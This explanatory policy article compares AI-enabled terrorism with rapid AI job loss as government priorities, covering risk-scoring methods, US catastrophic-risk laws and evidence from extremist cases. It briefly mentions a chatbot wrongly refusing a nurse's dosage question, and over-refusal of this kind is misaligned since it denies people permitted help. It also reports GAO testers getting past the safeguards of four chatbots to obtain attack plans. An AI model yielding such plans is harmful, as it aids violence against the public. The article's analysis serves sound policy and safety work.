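# How to assess AI-enabled terrorism and rapid job loss as policy priorities

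## The two harms and what it means to make one a priority

AI-enabled terrorism is politically or ideologically motivated violence in which an AI system helped with planning, weapons, targeting or training. Rapid job loss from AI is a large fall in employment over a few months or years, as many employers find at about the same time that software can do work they pay people to do. Legislators, researchers and some AI companies want governments to prepare for both. The two problems have little in common, but they compete for the same legislative time, budgets and rules about what AI companies may sell, so a government ends up ranking them even if it doesn't intend to.

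A recent arrest illustrates the terrorism case. In late August 2026, Montreal police detained a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack for extremist reasons. They allege that the teenager used AI in the possible planning but have released little else, according to *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) of how extremists use chatbots.

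In an imaginary case of job loss, an insurance company employs forty clerks to answer customers' letters. It buys a program that drafts the replies, finds that fifteen people can check the drafts, and lets the other twenty-five go. They can look for work at other insurers, but if most insurers do the same thing in the same year, few such jobs will be left.

### How the harms differ

Terrorist attacks are deliberate. Attackers choose the time and place, and they try another approach if the first is blocked. Attacks are also rare and sudden, and their victims can be identified afterwards. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. If that's right, a tool that supplies capability could raise the number of attacks without making anyone more extreme.

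The insurer's clerks can lose their jobs without anyone intending harm. The insurer bought a lawful product and used it as the seller meant. The loss falls on many households at once, and some people never learn that they were affected, such as a school-leaver who would have applied for a clerk's job that the insurer no longer advertises. The job losses also produce the saving that makes the software worth buying. Fifteen people now answer letters that took forty, and somebody gains through lower premiums, higher profits or better pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish automating technologies from labor-augmenting ones in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, and one program can be either, depending on how the employer uses it. A second insurer might keep all forty clerks and answer every letter the same day.

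A government can ask AI companies for safeguards against terrorism because a company can try to refuse a bomb-maker while still serving everyone else. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, account suspensions and other measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. They don't work for job loss, because the tasks that can displace workers when AI does them, such as drafting letters, are what the customer paid for.

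The contrast between the two harms is not absolute. CSIS, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism as well as extremists, often at some risk to privacy, so security policy also has benefits to protect. Job loss might itself contribute to violence. Veilleux-Lepage (2026), in *Beyond Misuse*, treats AI as a possible source of grievance, and ICCT gives job losses as one example of how AI could create grievances. If job loss does contribute to violence, supporting the unemployed would help slightly to prevent terrorism, but someone would have to estimate the effect before it could count for much in a comparison.

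### What a government spends on a priority

Making a harm a priority first requires attention, because policymakers won't commit other resources without it. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (Brookings, 2026) cites the political scientist John Kingdon's finding that an unfortunate condition becomes a "problem" only once enough people and elected officials believe it must change. By that test, AI's effect on work became a problem in the United States only in 2026. About three-quarters of adults in recent surveys fear job losses from AI, but the subject was barely on the federal agenda before then.

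AI-enabled terrorism got Congress's attention a little sooner than rapid job loss. In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require yearly assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI. In March 2026 August Pfluger, the chairman of its counterterrorism subcommittee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, for a wider review. He conceded in his letter that the challenges "are not well understood", as quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). Studying the threat seems a fair use of attention, because it costs little compared with most of what a government might do afterwards.

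Money is the obvious cost of making either harm a priority. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, defines value for money as how far a proposal makes the most of "social value within a constrained budget". Social value covers everything that affects residents' wellbeing, including security and economic prosperity, so in principle the same appraisal can count both harms.

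A legal restriction can cost the treasury almost nothing and still be expensive. A rule that an insurer must have a human handle every letter costs the insurer, and then its customers. British officials therefore have to count costs to businesses, households and charities as well as to their own department. Since 1993, an executive order has required US agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, as Robinson describes in *Guidance is not enough*. The detailed guidance on how to do this changes with administrations, and the Trump administration rescinded a 2023 update in January 2025.

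Restrictions on AI can also prevent people from benefiting from it. A chatbot may refuse to answer a nurse's question about a toxic dose because it misclassifies her as a poisoner, or a bank may put off a useful program because the law on automation is unclear. No budget records these losses, and an assessment that leaves them out will make almost any restriction look good.

### The questions an assessment has to answer

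Before a government puts either harm near the top of its list, its analysts need at least rough answers to these:

- How likely is the harm, and how much does AI change that likelihood?
- How bad would it be?
- How soon could it come? A measure that takes five years to build is no use against something two years off.
- How reversible is it? Death is permanent, while a clerk who loses a job in June may have another by September, or may not. The question applies to decisions too. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall one once it is in circulation, as Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, points out.
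- How much would a given measure reduce the harm?
- What would the measure cost, with the benefits forgone included?

Several of these need a term that has a precise meaning here and a vaguer one in the news.

A **base rate** is how often something has happened in the past, used as the starting point for an estimate. If thieves took 6 of the 300 bicycles at a station last year, the estimate for next year should start at 2%. If a pocket-sized lock cutter then goes on sale, the estimate should rise. Most of the disagreement about AI is over how much to adjust estimates based on past rates. The record of past attacks comes almost entirely from years without capable chatbots, and the record of past layoffs involves other technologies.

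**Uplift** is what a person can do with AI help beyond what the same person could do with a search engine, books and other people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. Suppose twenty home cooks try a soufflé with cookbooks, the internet and a phone, and eight succeed. Of twenty similar cooks who also have a chatbot, twelve succeed. The ratio is 12/8, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot added nothing. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability. The ratio needs to be reported with its baseline, because a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5 but are very different threats.

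People also use "uplift" more loosely. Tech Against Terrorism reports "usable uplift" in about a third of the responses it collected from 27 models, meaning that the text went beyond what a web search easily finds. This rates the answers themselves, whereas measuring uplift in the stricter sense requires observing people attempt a task, because a correct answer may not help someone who can't carry it out.

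On the jobs side, **exposure** is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. A chatbot can draft a primary-school teacher's lesson plans, reports and letters to parents, so the teacher's exposure is high, but the class still needs an adult in the room. The score doesn't measure job losses, though a worker who reads that her occupation is "highly exposed" may reasonably conclude that her job is in danger, as IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) points out. Exposure scores are also estimated rather than observed. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls them conjecture, and *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) found that average scores differed 3.6-fold depending on which AI model did the scoring.

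**Displacement** is the loss of a job because the work is no longer needed, whether or not the worker finds another. A supermarket installs self-checkout and lets a cashier go, and the bakery across the road hires her the following week. She was out of work for a few days, and she still counts as displaced. A cashier who loses the job for turning up late does not, and neither does the school-leaver who never got an interview, which is one reason a count of displaced workers can miss part of the damage. (British appraisers use the same word for something else, a gain in one place that comes at the expense of a neighbouring one.)

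### Why a grave harm can be a poor use of the next dollar

**Expected harm** is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. When several outcomes are possible, the analyst multiplies the damage from each by its probability and adds up the results. For example, suppose a phone owner has a 10% chance this year of cracking the screen, which costs $200 to repair, and a 1% chance of losing the phone, which is worth $800. The expected harm is $20 plus $8, or $28.

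A $10 case cuts the chance of a cracked screen from 10% to 4%, which saves the owner $12 on average, so it is worth buying. A $15 tracking tag halves the chance of losing the phone for good, but that saves only $4 on average, so the tag isn't worth buying. The owner should buy the case and not the tag, even though losing the phone is four times as bad as cracking the screen.

Governments face the same calculation on a larger scale. Suppose one harm has an expected cost of $20 billion a year, and the best remaining measure against it costs $500 million and reduces it by 1%, saving $200 million. A second harm has an expected cost of only $2 billion a year, but spending $500 million reduces it by 40%, saving $800 million. Each extra dollar saves 40 cents if spent on the larger harm and $1.60 if spent on the smaller one. Returns are often low for dangers that governments have long taken seriously,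 because they have already bought the cheap and effective measures. But a different estimate can reverse the ranking. If the measure against the larger harm reduced it by 5% instead of 1%, it would save $1 billion, twice its price. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much each measure would help, which is usually what advocates on either side are least able to estimate.

This arithmetic can only partly settle a ranking. The UK government tells its officials to use benefit-cost ratios only to compare ways of meeting the same objective, and preventing attacks and protecting livelihoods are different objectives. Officials also have to weigh who bears the costs and consider benefits that can't be priced, and the government warns them that standard ranges often miss rare, extreme outcomes. The sums are still worth doing, if only because whoever proposes a measure has to write down what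 it would achieve.

### Use, difference and prevention

A burglar looks up a street on a map app and then breaks into a house there. He used the app, but it probably made no difference, since he could have found the street without it. Whether a law restricting map apps would have prevented the burglary is a separate question. These three claims are easy to tell apart in the burglar's case, but people writing about AI regularly confuse them.

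Some of the best-known evidence shows what AI could do but not whether anyone has used it that way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, reports that GAO investigators posing as attackers got workable plans from four leading chatbots. The test shows what the chatbots will produce, but not whether a real attacker has asked for such a plan or benefited from one. Exposure scores are similar evidence in the jobs debate because they estimate what AI could do.

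Evidence that terrorists used AI does not show that AI made a difference, but the two are easy to confuse. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes terrorists using chatbots to get instructions. It calls AI's role "pivotal" because the chatbots provided information that facilitated the harm. But the information was pivotal only if the attackers would have failed, or done less damage, without it. A better question is how AI has changed bad actors' "ability to conduct terrorist activities", which Pfluger asked in a letter quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

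Layoffs raise the same difficulty, because an employer's stated reason establishes little about what would have happened without AI. Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026 and cited a pivot to AI. Brookings notes that commentators have read this year's layoff announcements from technology companies both as a sign of what is coming and as "AI washing", which means using AI as a respectable excuse for layoffs that result from earlier over-hiring.

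The claim that a policy would prevent a harm needs its own evidence. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the GAO test, said that unless Congress acts it is "a question of when—not if" someone uses AI to carry out a major attack. Her statement predicts an attack and also implies that an act of Congress would prevent it. GAO itself made no recommendations. An attacker refused by one chatbot may turn to another chatbot, an open-weight model, or a library. An employer barred from replacing clerks with software may move the work abroad.

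The UK government uses "deadweight" for what would have happened without the measure and "additionality" for what happens because of it. The comparison is with business as usual, in which police keep investigating, AI companies keep adding safeguards and displaced clerks keep applying for jobs. If an analyst is too pessimistic about business as usual, almost any measure will look worthwhile, while too much optimism has the opposite effect.

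A policy that works by taking away AI's help can prevent a harm only if AI made a difference to it, but other policies can help even if AI contributed nothing. A would-be attacker who learns nothing new from a chatbot still leaves a record of having asked, and a company that reports the conversation to the police might stop the attack. Unemployment insurance pays a displaced clerk whether the cause was software, a tariff or a bad year for insurers. Measures like these can be worth adopting while people still disagree about what AI caused.

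## Writing scenarios that can be compared

"AI terrorism" and "mass unemployment" are too vague to be given a probability. One official may picture a knife attack that a teenager planned with a chatbot while another pictures the release of a pathogen, and their estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand even if they agree on how likely each attack is. "Mass unemployment" could mean heavy job losses in call centres or unemployment on the scale of the 1930s.

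An analyst has to give each scenario a size, a speed, a place and a time limit so that people can estimate it. "Terrorists use AI to kill a lot of people" might become "between 2027 and 2031, an attack in the United States kills at least 100 people within a day, and would have killed far fewer without AI." At the end of 2031, anyone could check most of that. The last clause would take judgement, but it excludes attacks in which the attackers used a chatbot and gained nothing from it.

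### How the UK scores a risk

British officials have a well-documented method for writing scenarios that can be compared. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It lists 95 risks, counting a few variants separately. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how they are scored.

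For each risk, the responsible department first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after officials exclude the highly unlikely ones. According to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments should base it on material such as intelligence reports, datasets and historical precedent. Under the guidance, every risk gets such a scenario so that officials don't compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. People often make this mistake with AI, for example by comparing an engineered pandemic with an average year in the job market. A scenario can be set in a specific place, such as London, even if something similar could happen elsewhere.

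The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period, and puts it in one of five bands. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two for malicious acts because those threats change faster. To estimate the chance of an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. AI would mostly affect the estimate by changing the attackers' capability.

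Impact gets a separate score. Officials rate the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combine the ratings into one number. The likelihood bands and two of the impact indicators, as the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives them, are:

| Score | Likelihood: chance in the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
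|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

After outside experts challenge the scores, officials plot each risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. They also rate their confidence in each score. In the 2026 matrix, terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places have an impact of 4 and a likelihood above 25%. That point is an average over several kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how likely an attack with 100 deaths is.

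One problem with using the method to compare terrorism with job loss is that likelihood scores depend on the period they cover. Suppose an attack has a steady 4% chance of happening in any two years, which earns a likelihood score of 3. Over five years, its chance is 1 − 0.96^2.5, or about 9.7%, which would earn a 4 even though the danger is the same. A comparison between an attack and a non-malicious harm therefore needs to use the same period for both.

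The top of the scale is also a problem, because an attack that kills 10,000 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 1,001. This matters a lot to someone calculating expected harm, but hardly at all to an official deciding which emergencies to plan for, since both attacks call for a great deal of planning.

A single worst case can also mislead planners. The register's pandemic scenario before 2023 assumed an illness like influenza, which was a poor match for Covid-19. The UK government has since started using several varied scenarios to assess a risk's impact. That seems right for AI too, because a small attack and a very large one differ in likelihood, in weapons and probably in which safeguards would help.

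### Risks that build up slowly

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a bombing. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Jarvis (2026) confirmed this in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, when asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. But departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so AI can still raise the score of an attack.

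The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks. To produce it, the government gathered evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might worsen one another. It did not score likelihood or impact, because it considers probability estimates less effective for systemic, enduring problems. The list includes changes in the nature of terrorism, the use and capability of AI, and skills shortages, but has no entry for mass unemployment.

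An analyst who looks up the two harms will therefore find a probability band for terrorist attacks but nothing comparable for job loss. This difference comes from how officials sort risks, not from a judgement that job loss matters less. The sorting also fits abrupt unemployment poorly. A jump in unemployment over two years is far quicker than climate change or population ageing, and governments treated unemployment as an emergency in the spring of 2020.

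### What counts as a catastrophe in US law

American legislators have also written thresholds into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk" from frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computation to train. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

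The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which is a rough test of uplift (how much the model adds to what people could already do).

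New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 aligned the definition with California's, including its lower threshold of more than 50 people. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Ten million people could lose their jobs to AI without meeting either definition, because a lost salary isn't damage to property and separate decisions by thousands of employers aren't a single incident. Even if a court interpreted both terms broadly, none of the listed routes covers a company that buys software and uses it as the seller intended.

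The definitions miss some terrorism as well. If a chatbot helped someone plan a bombing that killed 100 people, the death toll would be well above the threshold, but the attack wouldn't count because conventional explosives aren't among the listed weapons. The two laws determine which risks developers must report on, and someone ranking public priorities needs wider definitions.

### A threshold for unemployment

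A usable threshold for job loss needs a number that officials already publish. The obvious choice is the unemployment rate, the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. The US labour force is about 170 million, so each percentage point is roughly 1.7 million people. Three measurable versions of "abrupt job loss from AI" would be:

- The national unemployment rate passes 10% within 24 months of starting to rise.
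- The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job falls by four percentage points within 24 months. This catches people who give up looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. The same measure for ages 20 to 24 would pick up many young people who never get a first job.
- Employers displace one million workers within four years because AI does their work. This is closest to what people worry about and the hardest to count, since no official series records why a job ended with much reliability.

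An advantage of the first version is that it can be compared with a long record of unemployment. The figures from 2007 onwards come from the monthly survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. That survey began in 1940, so the Depression figures are later reconstructions, and they are lower if people on government work relief are counted as employed.

| Episode | Before | Peak | Time taken |
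|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | About 3% in 1929 | About 25% in 1933 | 4 years |
| Great Recession | 5.0% in December 2007 | 10.0% in October 2009 | 22 months |
| Covid-19 | 3.5% in February 2020 | 14.8% in April 2020 | 2 months |

A rise in unemployment past 10% within two years would be about as large and as fast as the rise during the Great Recession. It would be a familiar kind of disaster, though its cause, and perhaps its duration, would be new.

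Each scenario should list duration separately from severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plot scenarios for loss of control over AI by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Scenarios for job loss should also cover both. Unemployment peaked far higher in April 2020 than in 2009, but the rate fell below 8% within six months. After the financial crisis, it stayed above 8% for about three and a half years. If AI permanently took over the work, employers would have less reason to call people back than they did in the summer of 2020.

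### What 272 experts said about both harms

Thresholds like these make it possible to ask people for probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that did so for 24 kinds of AI risk, with weapons and unemployment on the same scale. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Its three rounds ran between September and November 2025. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, most of them from universities and other research organisations, and 214 completed every round.

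Panellists rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 panellists, 84 claimed expertise in "weapons and cyberattacks" and 66 in "inequality and unemployment". For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the years to 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Putting 20 points on catastrophic, 30 on severe, 30 on substantial and 20 on minor would give a mean severity of 3.5 out of 5.

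The experts did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

Weapons and cyberattacks had a mean severity of 3.49 under business as usual, tied for the highest of any risk. Their average probability of catastrophe was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 28%. Pragmatic mitigations lowered it to 12%. Inequality and unemployment was not among the five most severe risks, the fifth of which scored 3.44. But its probability of catastrophe was still 11% with mitigations, almost the same as for weapons and cyberattacks.

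The fall for weapons was among the largest in the study. Panellists may think measures against misuse work better than measures against inequality, or weapons may have started higher and so had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. They also didn't ask panellists which measures would work or what they would cost, so the study ranks dangers but doesn't show where additional money should go.

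There are reasons to think that a 12% chance of catastrophe within five years is too high. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and some had put themselves forward through a public form. Of the 826 people whom the researchers could track from invitation to response, only 163 took part, and people who worry about AI risk seem more likely to take part in such a survey. The people who rated each risk had also chosen to work on it, and earlier research found that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The researchers report that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is weak reassurance because it would allow a true figure of 1.2%.

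The breadth of the categories is a bigger problem for this comparison. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes criminals' malware and national programmes for autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers using chatbots. The unemployment category covers automated jobs, worse jobs, exploitative dependence on employers and social inequality generally. Nobody on the panel gave a probability for AI-enabled terrorism or for a sudden rise in unemployment, and the study's figures shouldn't be used as estimates of either.

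Treating a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally catastrophic on the severity scale implies a value of $100,000 per death, less than a hundredth of what US regulators typically use. The "severe" level runs from 100 deaths up to a million, so an attack that kills 100 people and one that kills 10,000 get the same rating. If AI displaced a million workers over several years and each lost $100,000 in earnings, the total would be $100 billion. That gradual job loss would reach the threshold for "catastrophic", one level above the attack that killed 10,000 people.

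Panellists may not have reasoned this way. The scale also describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", which a million displaced workers would not cause, and none of its ten areas of harm is employment. One expert could have counted lost wages while another ignored them, and the average would not show the difference. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people can picture the thresholds more easily for security harms than for gradual social change. The near-tie between 12% and 11% is therefore very little evidence about which harm is worse. The study does support the more modest conclusion that many specialists take both harms seriously and expect neither to disappear with moderate policies.

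### Four reference scenarios

The estimates in later sections refer to the four scenarios below. All four are set in the United States from 2027 through 2031, so that the attacks and the job losses are compared over the same period.

| Scenario | Size | Speed | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | At least 100 deaths | Hours or days | Without AI the attack would have failed or killed fewer than half as many |
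| Large attack | At least 10,000 deaths | Deaths within a year of the attack | The same |
| Gradual job loss | One million workers displaced | Four years | Employers cut the jobs because AI does the work |
| Abrupt unemployment | National rate above 10% | Within 24 months of starting to rise | AI caused more than half of the rise |

The large attack would kill more than three times as many people as the attacks of September 11, 2001. It would almost certainly require a different kind of weapon from the small attack, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

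The two job scenarios differ more than they appear to. One million displaced workers over four years is about 21,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million and a half people in an ordinary month. Even if none of the million ever found another job, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.6 points, so the gradual scenario could happen in full without being visible in the national figures. In the abrupt scenario, if the unemployment rate started at 4.5%, more than nine million additional people would be out of work at once, and displaced clerks would be competing with each other for the remaining jobs. The abrupt scenario has no set duration, so an estimate of the harm should try both a few months and several years.

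"Small" and "large" apply only within each pair. The table does not show that 100 deaths are as bad as a million displacements, and an analyst who claims this has to argue for it.

The scenarios also overlap, so adding up their expected harm can count the same event twice. An attack that kills 10,000 people is also an attack that kills at least 100. If the chance of at least 100 deaths were 2% and the chance of at least 10,000 were 0.1%, the chance of an attack that kills at least 100 but fewer than 10,000 would be 1.9%, and the expected harm of the smaller attack should be calculated from that figure. Job-loss scenarios overlap too, because a rise in unemployment past 10% would almost certainly include the first million displaced workers.

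## Judging the evidence that AI helps people plan attacks

Both attack scenarios require AI to have made a large difference to the outcome. Nobody has measured that difference directly, so analysts have to infer it from records of real plots, interviews with former fighters, tests in which investigators pose as attackers, and benchmarks, which put the same questions to many models and score the answers. Two questions that Batalis (2026) uses in *What Did We Actually Measure?* help in judging all of this evidence: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? Much of the evidence is good support for a weaker claim than the one people cite it for.

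### Plots and attacks on record

Case records are the most direct evidence that extremists use AI. ICCT has counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and in October 2026 it published an analysis of twelve. The analysis covered only operations, not propaganda, which many extremists already make with AI.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a longer list of more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant". These cases involve at least 11 tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. Some of the cases may not be terrorism, because the list also covers other mass violence.

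Neither the 70 deaths nor the twelve plots show how often AI made a difference. The 70 people died in attacks that involved AI, but they might have died without it. ICCT chose its twelve plots because the plotters had used chatbots, so the sample can't show whether plotters who use chatbots get further than those who don't.

Individual cases are more informative. Six of those that press and research accounts describe are:

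| Case | Evidence that the person used AI | Did AI make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck explosion, Las Vegas, January 2025 | Logs show questions to ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding the police | Probably not: the driver was a serving Special Forces soldier |
| School stabbing, Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Researchers describe months of chatbot use on a manifesto and a plan | Probably not: a stabbing needs little technical help |
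| Foiled plot, Sarthe, France, 2025 | The suspect and his lawyer confirmed it | Unknown |
| Explosion at the Red Fort, Delhi, November 2025 | Tech Against Terrorism found that the group researched bomb-making with ChatGPT | Unknown |
| School shooting, Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | OpenAI had banned the suspect's account; a lawsuit alleges help with the attack | Unknown |
| Foiled plot, Montreal, August 2026 | Police allege it | Unknown |

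ASIS International, an association of security professionals, is the source for the Las Vegas and Finnish details and also describes the Canadian lawsuit. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the Delhi finding. *Killer Apps*, beSpacific's summary of research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), reports that OpenAI staff had flagged the Tumbler Ridge account for use linked to potential violence, and that the company banned the account but did not alert the police.

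AI's part in the planning is well documented in three of the six cases. The Delhi finding rests on one organisation's work, and the Canadian cases on a lawsuit and a police allegation. The public record does not show in any of the six that the attack would have failed, or done much less damage, without AI. The French case comes closest, because the 17-year-old suspect agreed that ChatGPT had influenced both his radicalisation and his planning, though a defendant has an obvious reason to share the blame with a chatbot. His statement is reported in the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), another machine-written entry in its incident database.

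This isn't evidence that AI made no difference. Prosecutors have to prove that a suspect intended and prepared an attack. They don't have to ask how the suspect would have managed with a search engine, so that stays unknown unless someone else asks.

The counts are probably also too low. Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism's director, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and miss every case that never led to a charge. However, a rising count doesn't by itself show that chatbots help plotters. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports a finding by the researchers Broekaert and Webber that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Chatbot use also spread among people with ordinary purposes, so some increase among plotters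 was likely even if the chatbots gave them nothing of value.

### What former Boko Haram members described

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, has the best evidence on how an organised group uses AI. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists, so they were well placed to know how the group used AI but don't represent ordinary fighters.

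According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both of the movement's main factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Fighters sent questions to commanders or to the unit, whose members queried the chatbots and sent back the answers. The units paid for subscriptions on several platforms. Foreign operatives came to the camps to teach, and about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session.

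Former members said the factions used AI to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. They also described gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI.

That limit matters because the accounts are hard to interpret. One fighter recalled that his group sent 200 men into a battle, lost 60, and then learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. A commander who had lost 60 men might reach the same conclusion without AI. In another account, AI use had a large effect on a unit, but most of that effect was harmful to the unit. Its fighters used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that they could cross trenches. Eight made the jump,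 and eighteen died in training, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

An armed group's spending on AI is more persuasive evidence than a former member's enthusiastic anecdotes. A group that pays for accounts, rations access and assigns people to the work presumably believes it gets something in return. This isn't proof, because businesses also buy software that turns out to be useless.

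A rise in a group's attacks is weak evidence that AI helped it plan them. The Islamic State West Africa Province, one of the two factions, carried out 20 attacks in 2024 and 92 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. But the interviewees said the foreign training sessions began in 2023, so the group was already learning to use AI in 2024, when it carried out far fewer attacks. A group's money, recruits and weapons also change from year to year, as does pressure from the army, and any of these could cause a large increase in attacks.

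Juelich's study therefore refutes the view that jihadists use AI mainly for propaganda, at least for this movement. It is much weaker evidence about the scenarios set in the United States. A person plotting alone in an American suburb usually can't test a chatbot's advice and survive its mistakes the way an insurgency with camps, captured weapons and foreign trainers can.

### The US government's covert tests

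GAO's investigators ran their own tests of chatbots in spring 2026. They picked the four most-used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) from usage statistics. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified each platform only by a letter, so readers can't tell which one gave which results.

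All four platforms produced a plan in under 12 hours. Each plan included a method and a specific location, and three also suggested a time. In each test, the platform's safeguards triggered at some point, and the investigators got past them. GAO judged every plan sufficient to carry out an attack. It based this judgement on research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and experts also advised on which parts it could check safely.

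GAO checked whether the model's plans were accurate and feasible, which most tests of chatbots don't do. Asking a model for a plan and publishing the alarming parts is easier, but it doesn't show whether the plan would work, because a plan can look expert and still depend on a wrong address or an impossible step.

The small number of tests is a lesser limitation than who ran them. All four tests succeeded, and if each is a random draw, that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47%, which would still be worrying. But the testers were investigators at a federal audit office, who are probably more patient and methodical than most would-be attackers. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

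The tests also lacked a comparison team with only a search engine. GAO's summary of the report says that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The claim about weeks or months is plausible, but a timed comparison would have been much better evidence for it. The tests also stopped at a plan, while attackers still have to obtain materials, make things work and avoid the police. GAO had good reasons not to test those steps, but without them "viable" doesn't describe an attacker's chances of success.

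GAO published written comments from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI with the report. In interviews, company officials generally said they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms, which commits them to very little. A more useful reply would give the share of conversations like GAO's that each platform's safeguards catch, including those the company spots only after the user has the answer.

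The report firmly supports the narrow conclusion that, in spring 2026, capable and persistent people could get usable attack plans from all four leading chatbots.

### How often chatbots give dangerous answers

Benchmarks cover more than GAO did, but in less depth. For its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism put nearly 2,500 prompts to 27 models. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. The prompts covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has catalogued.

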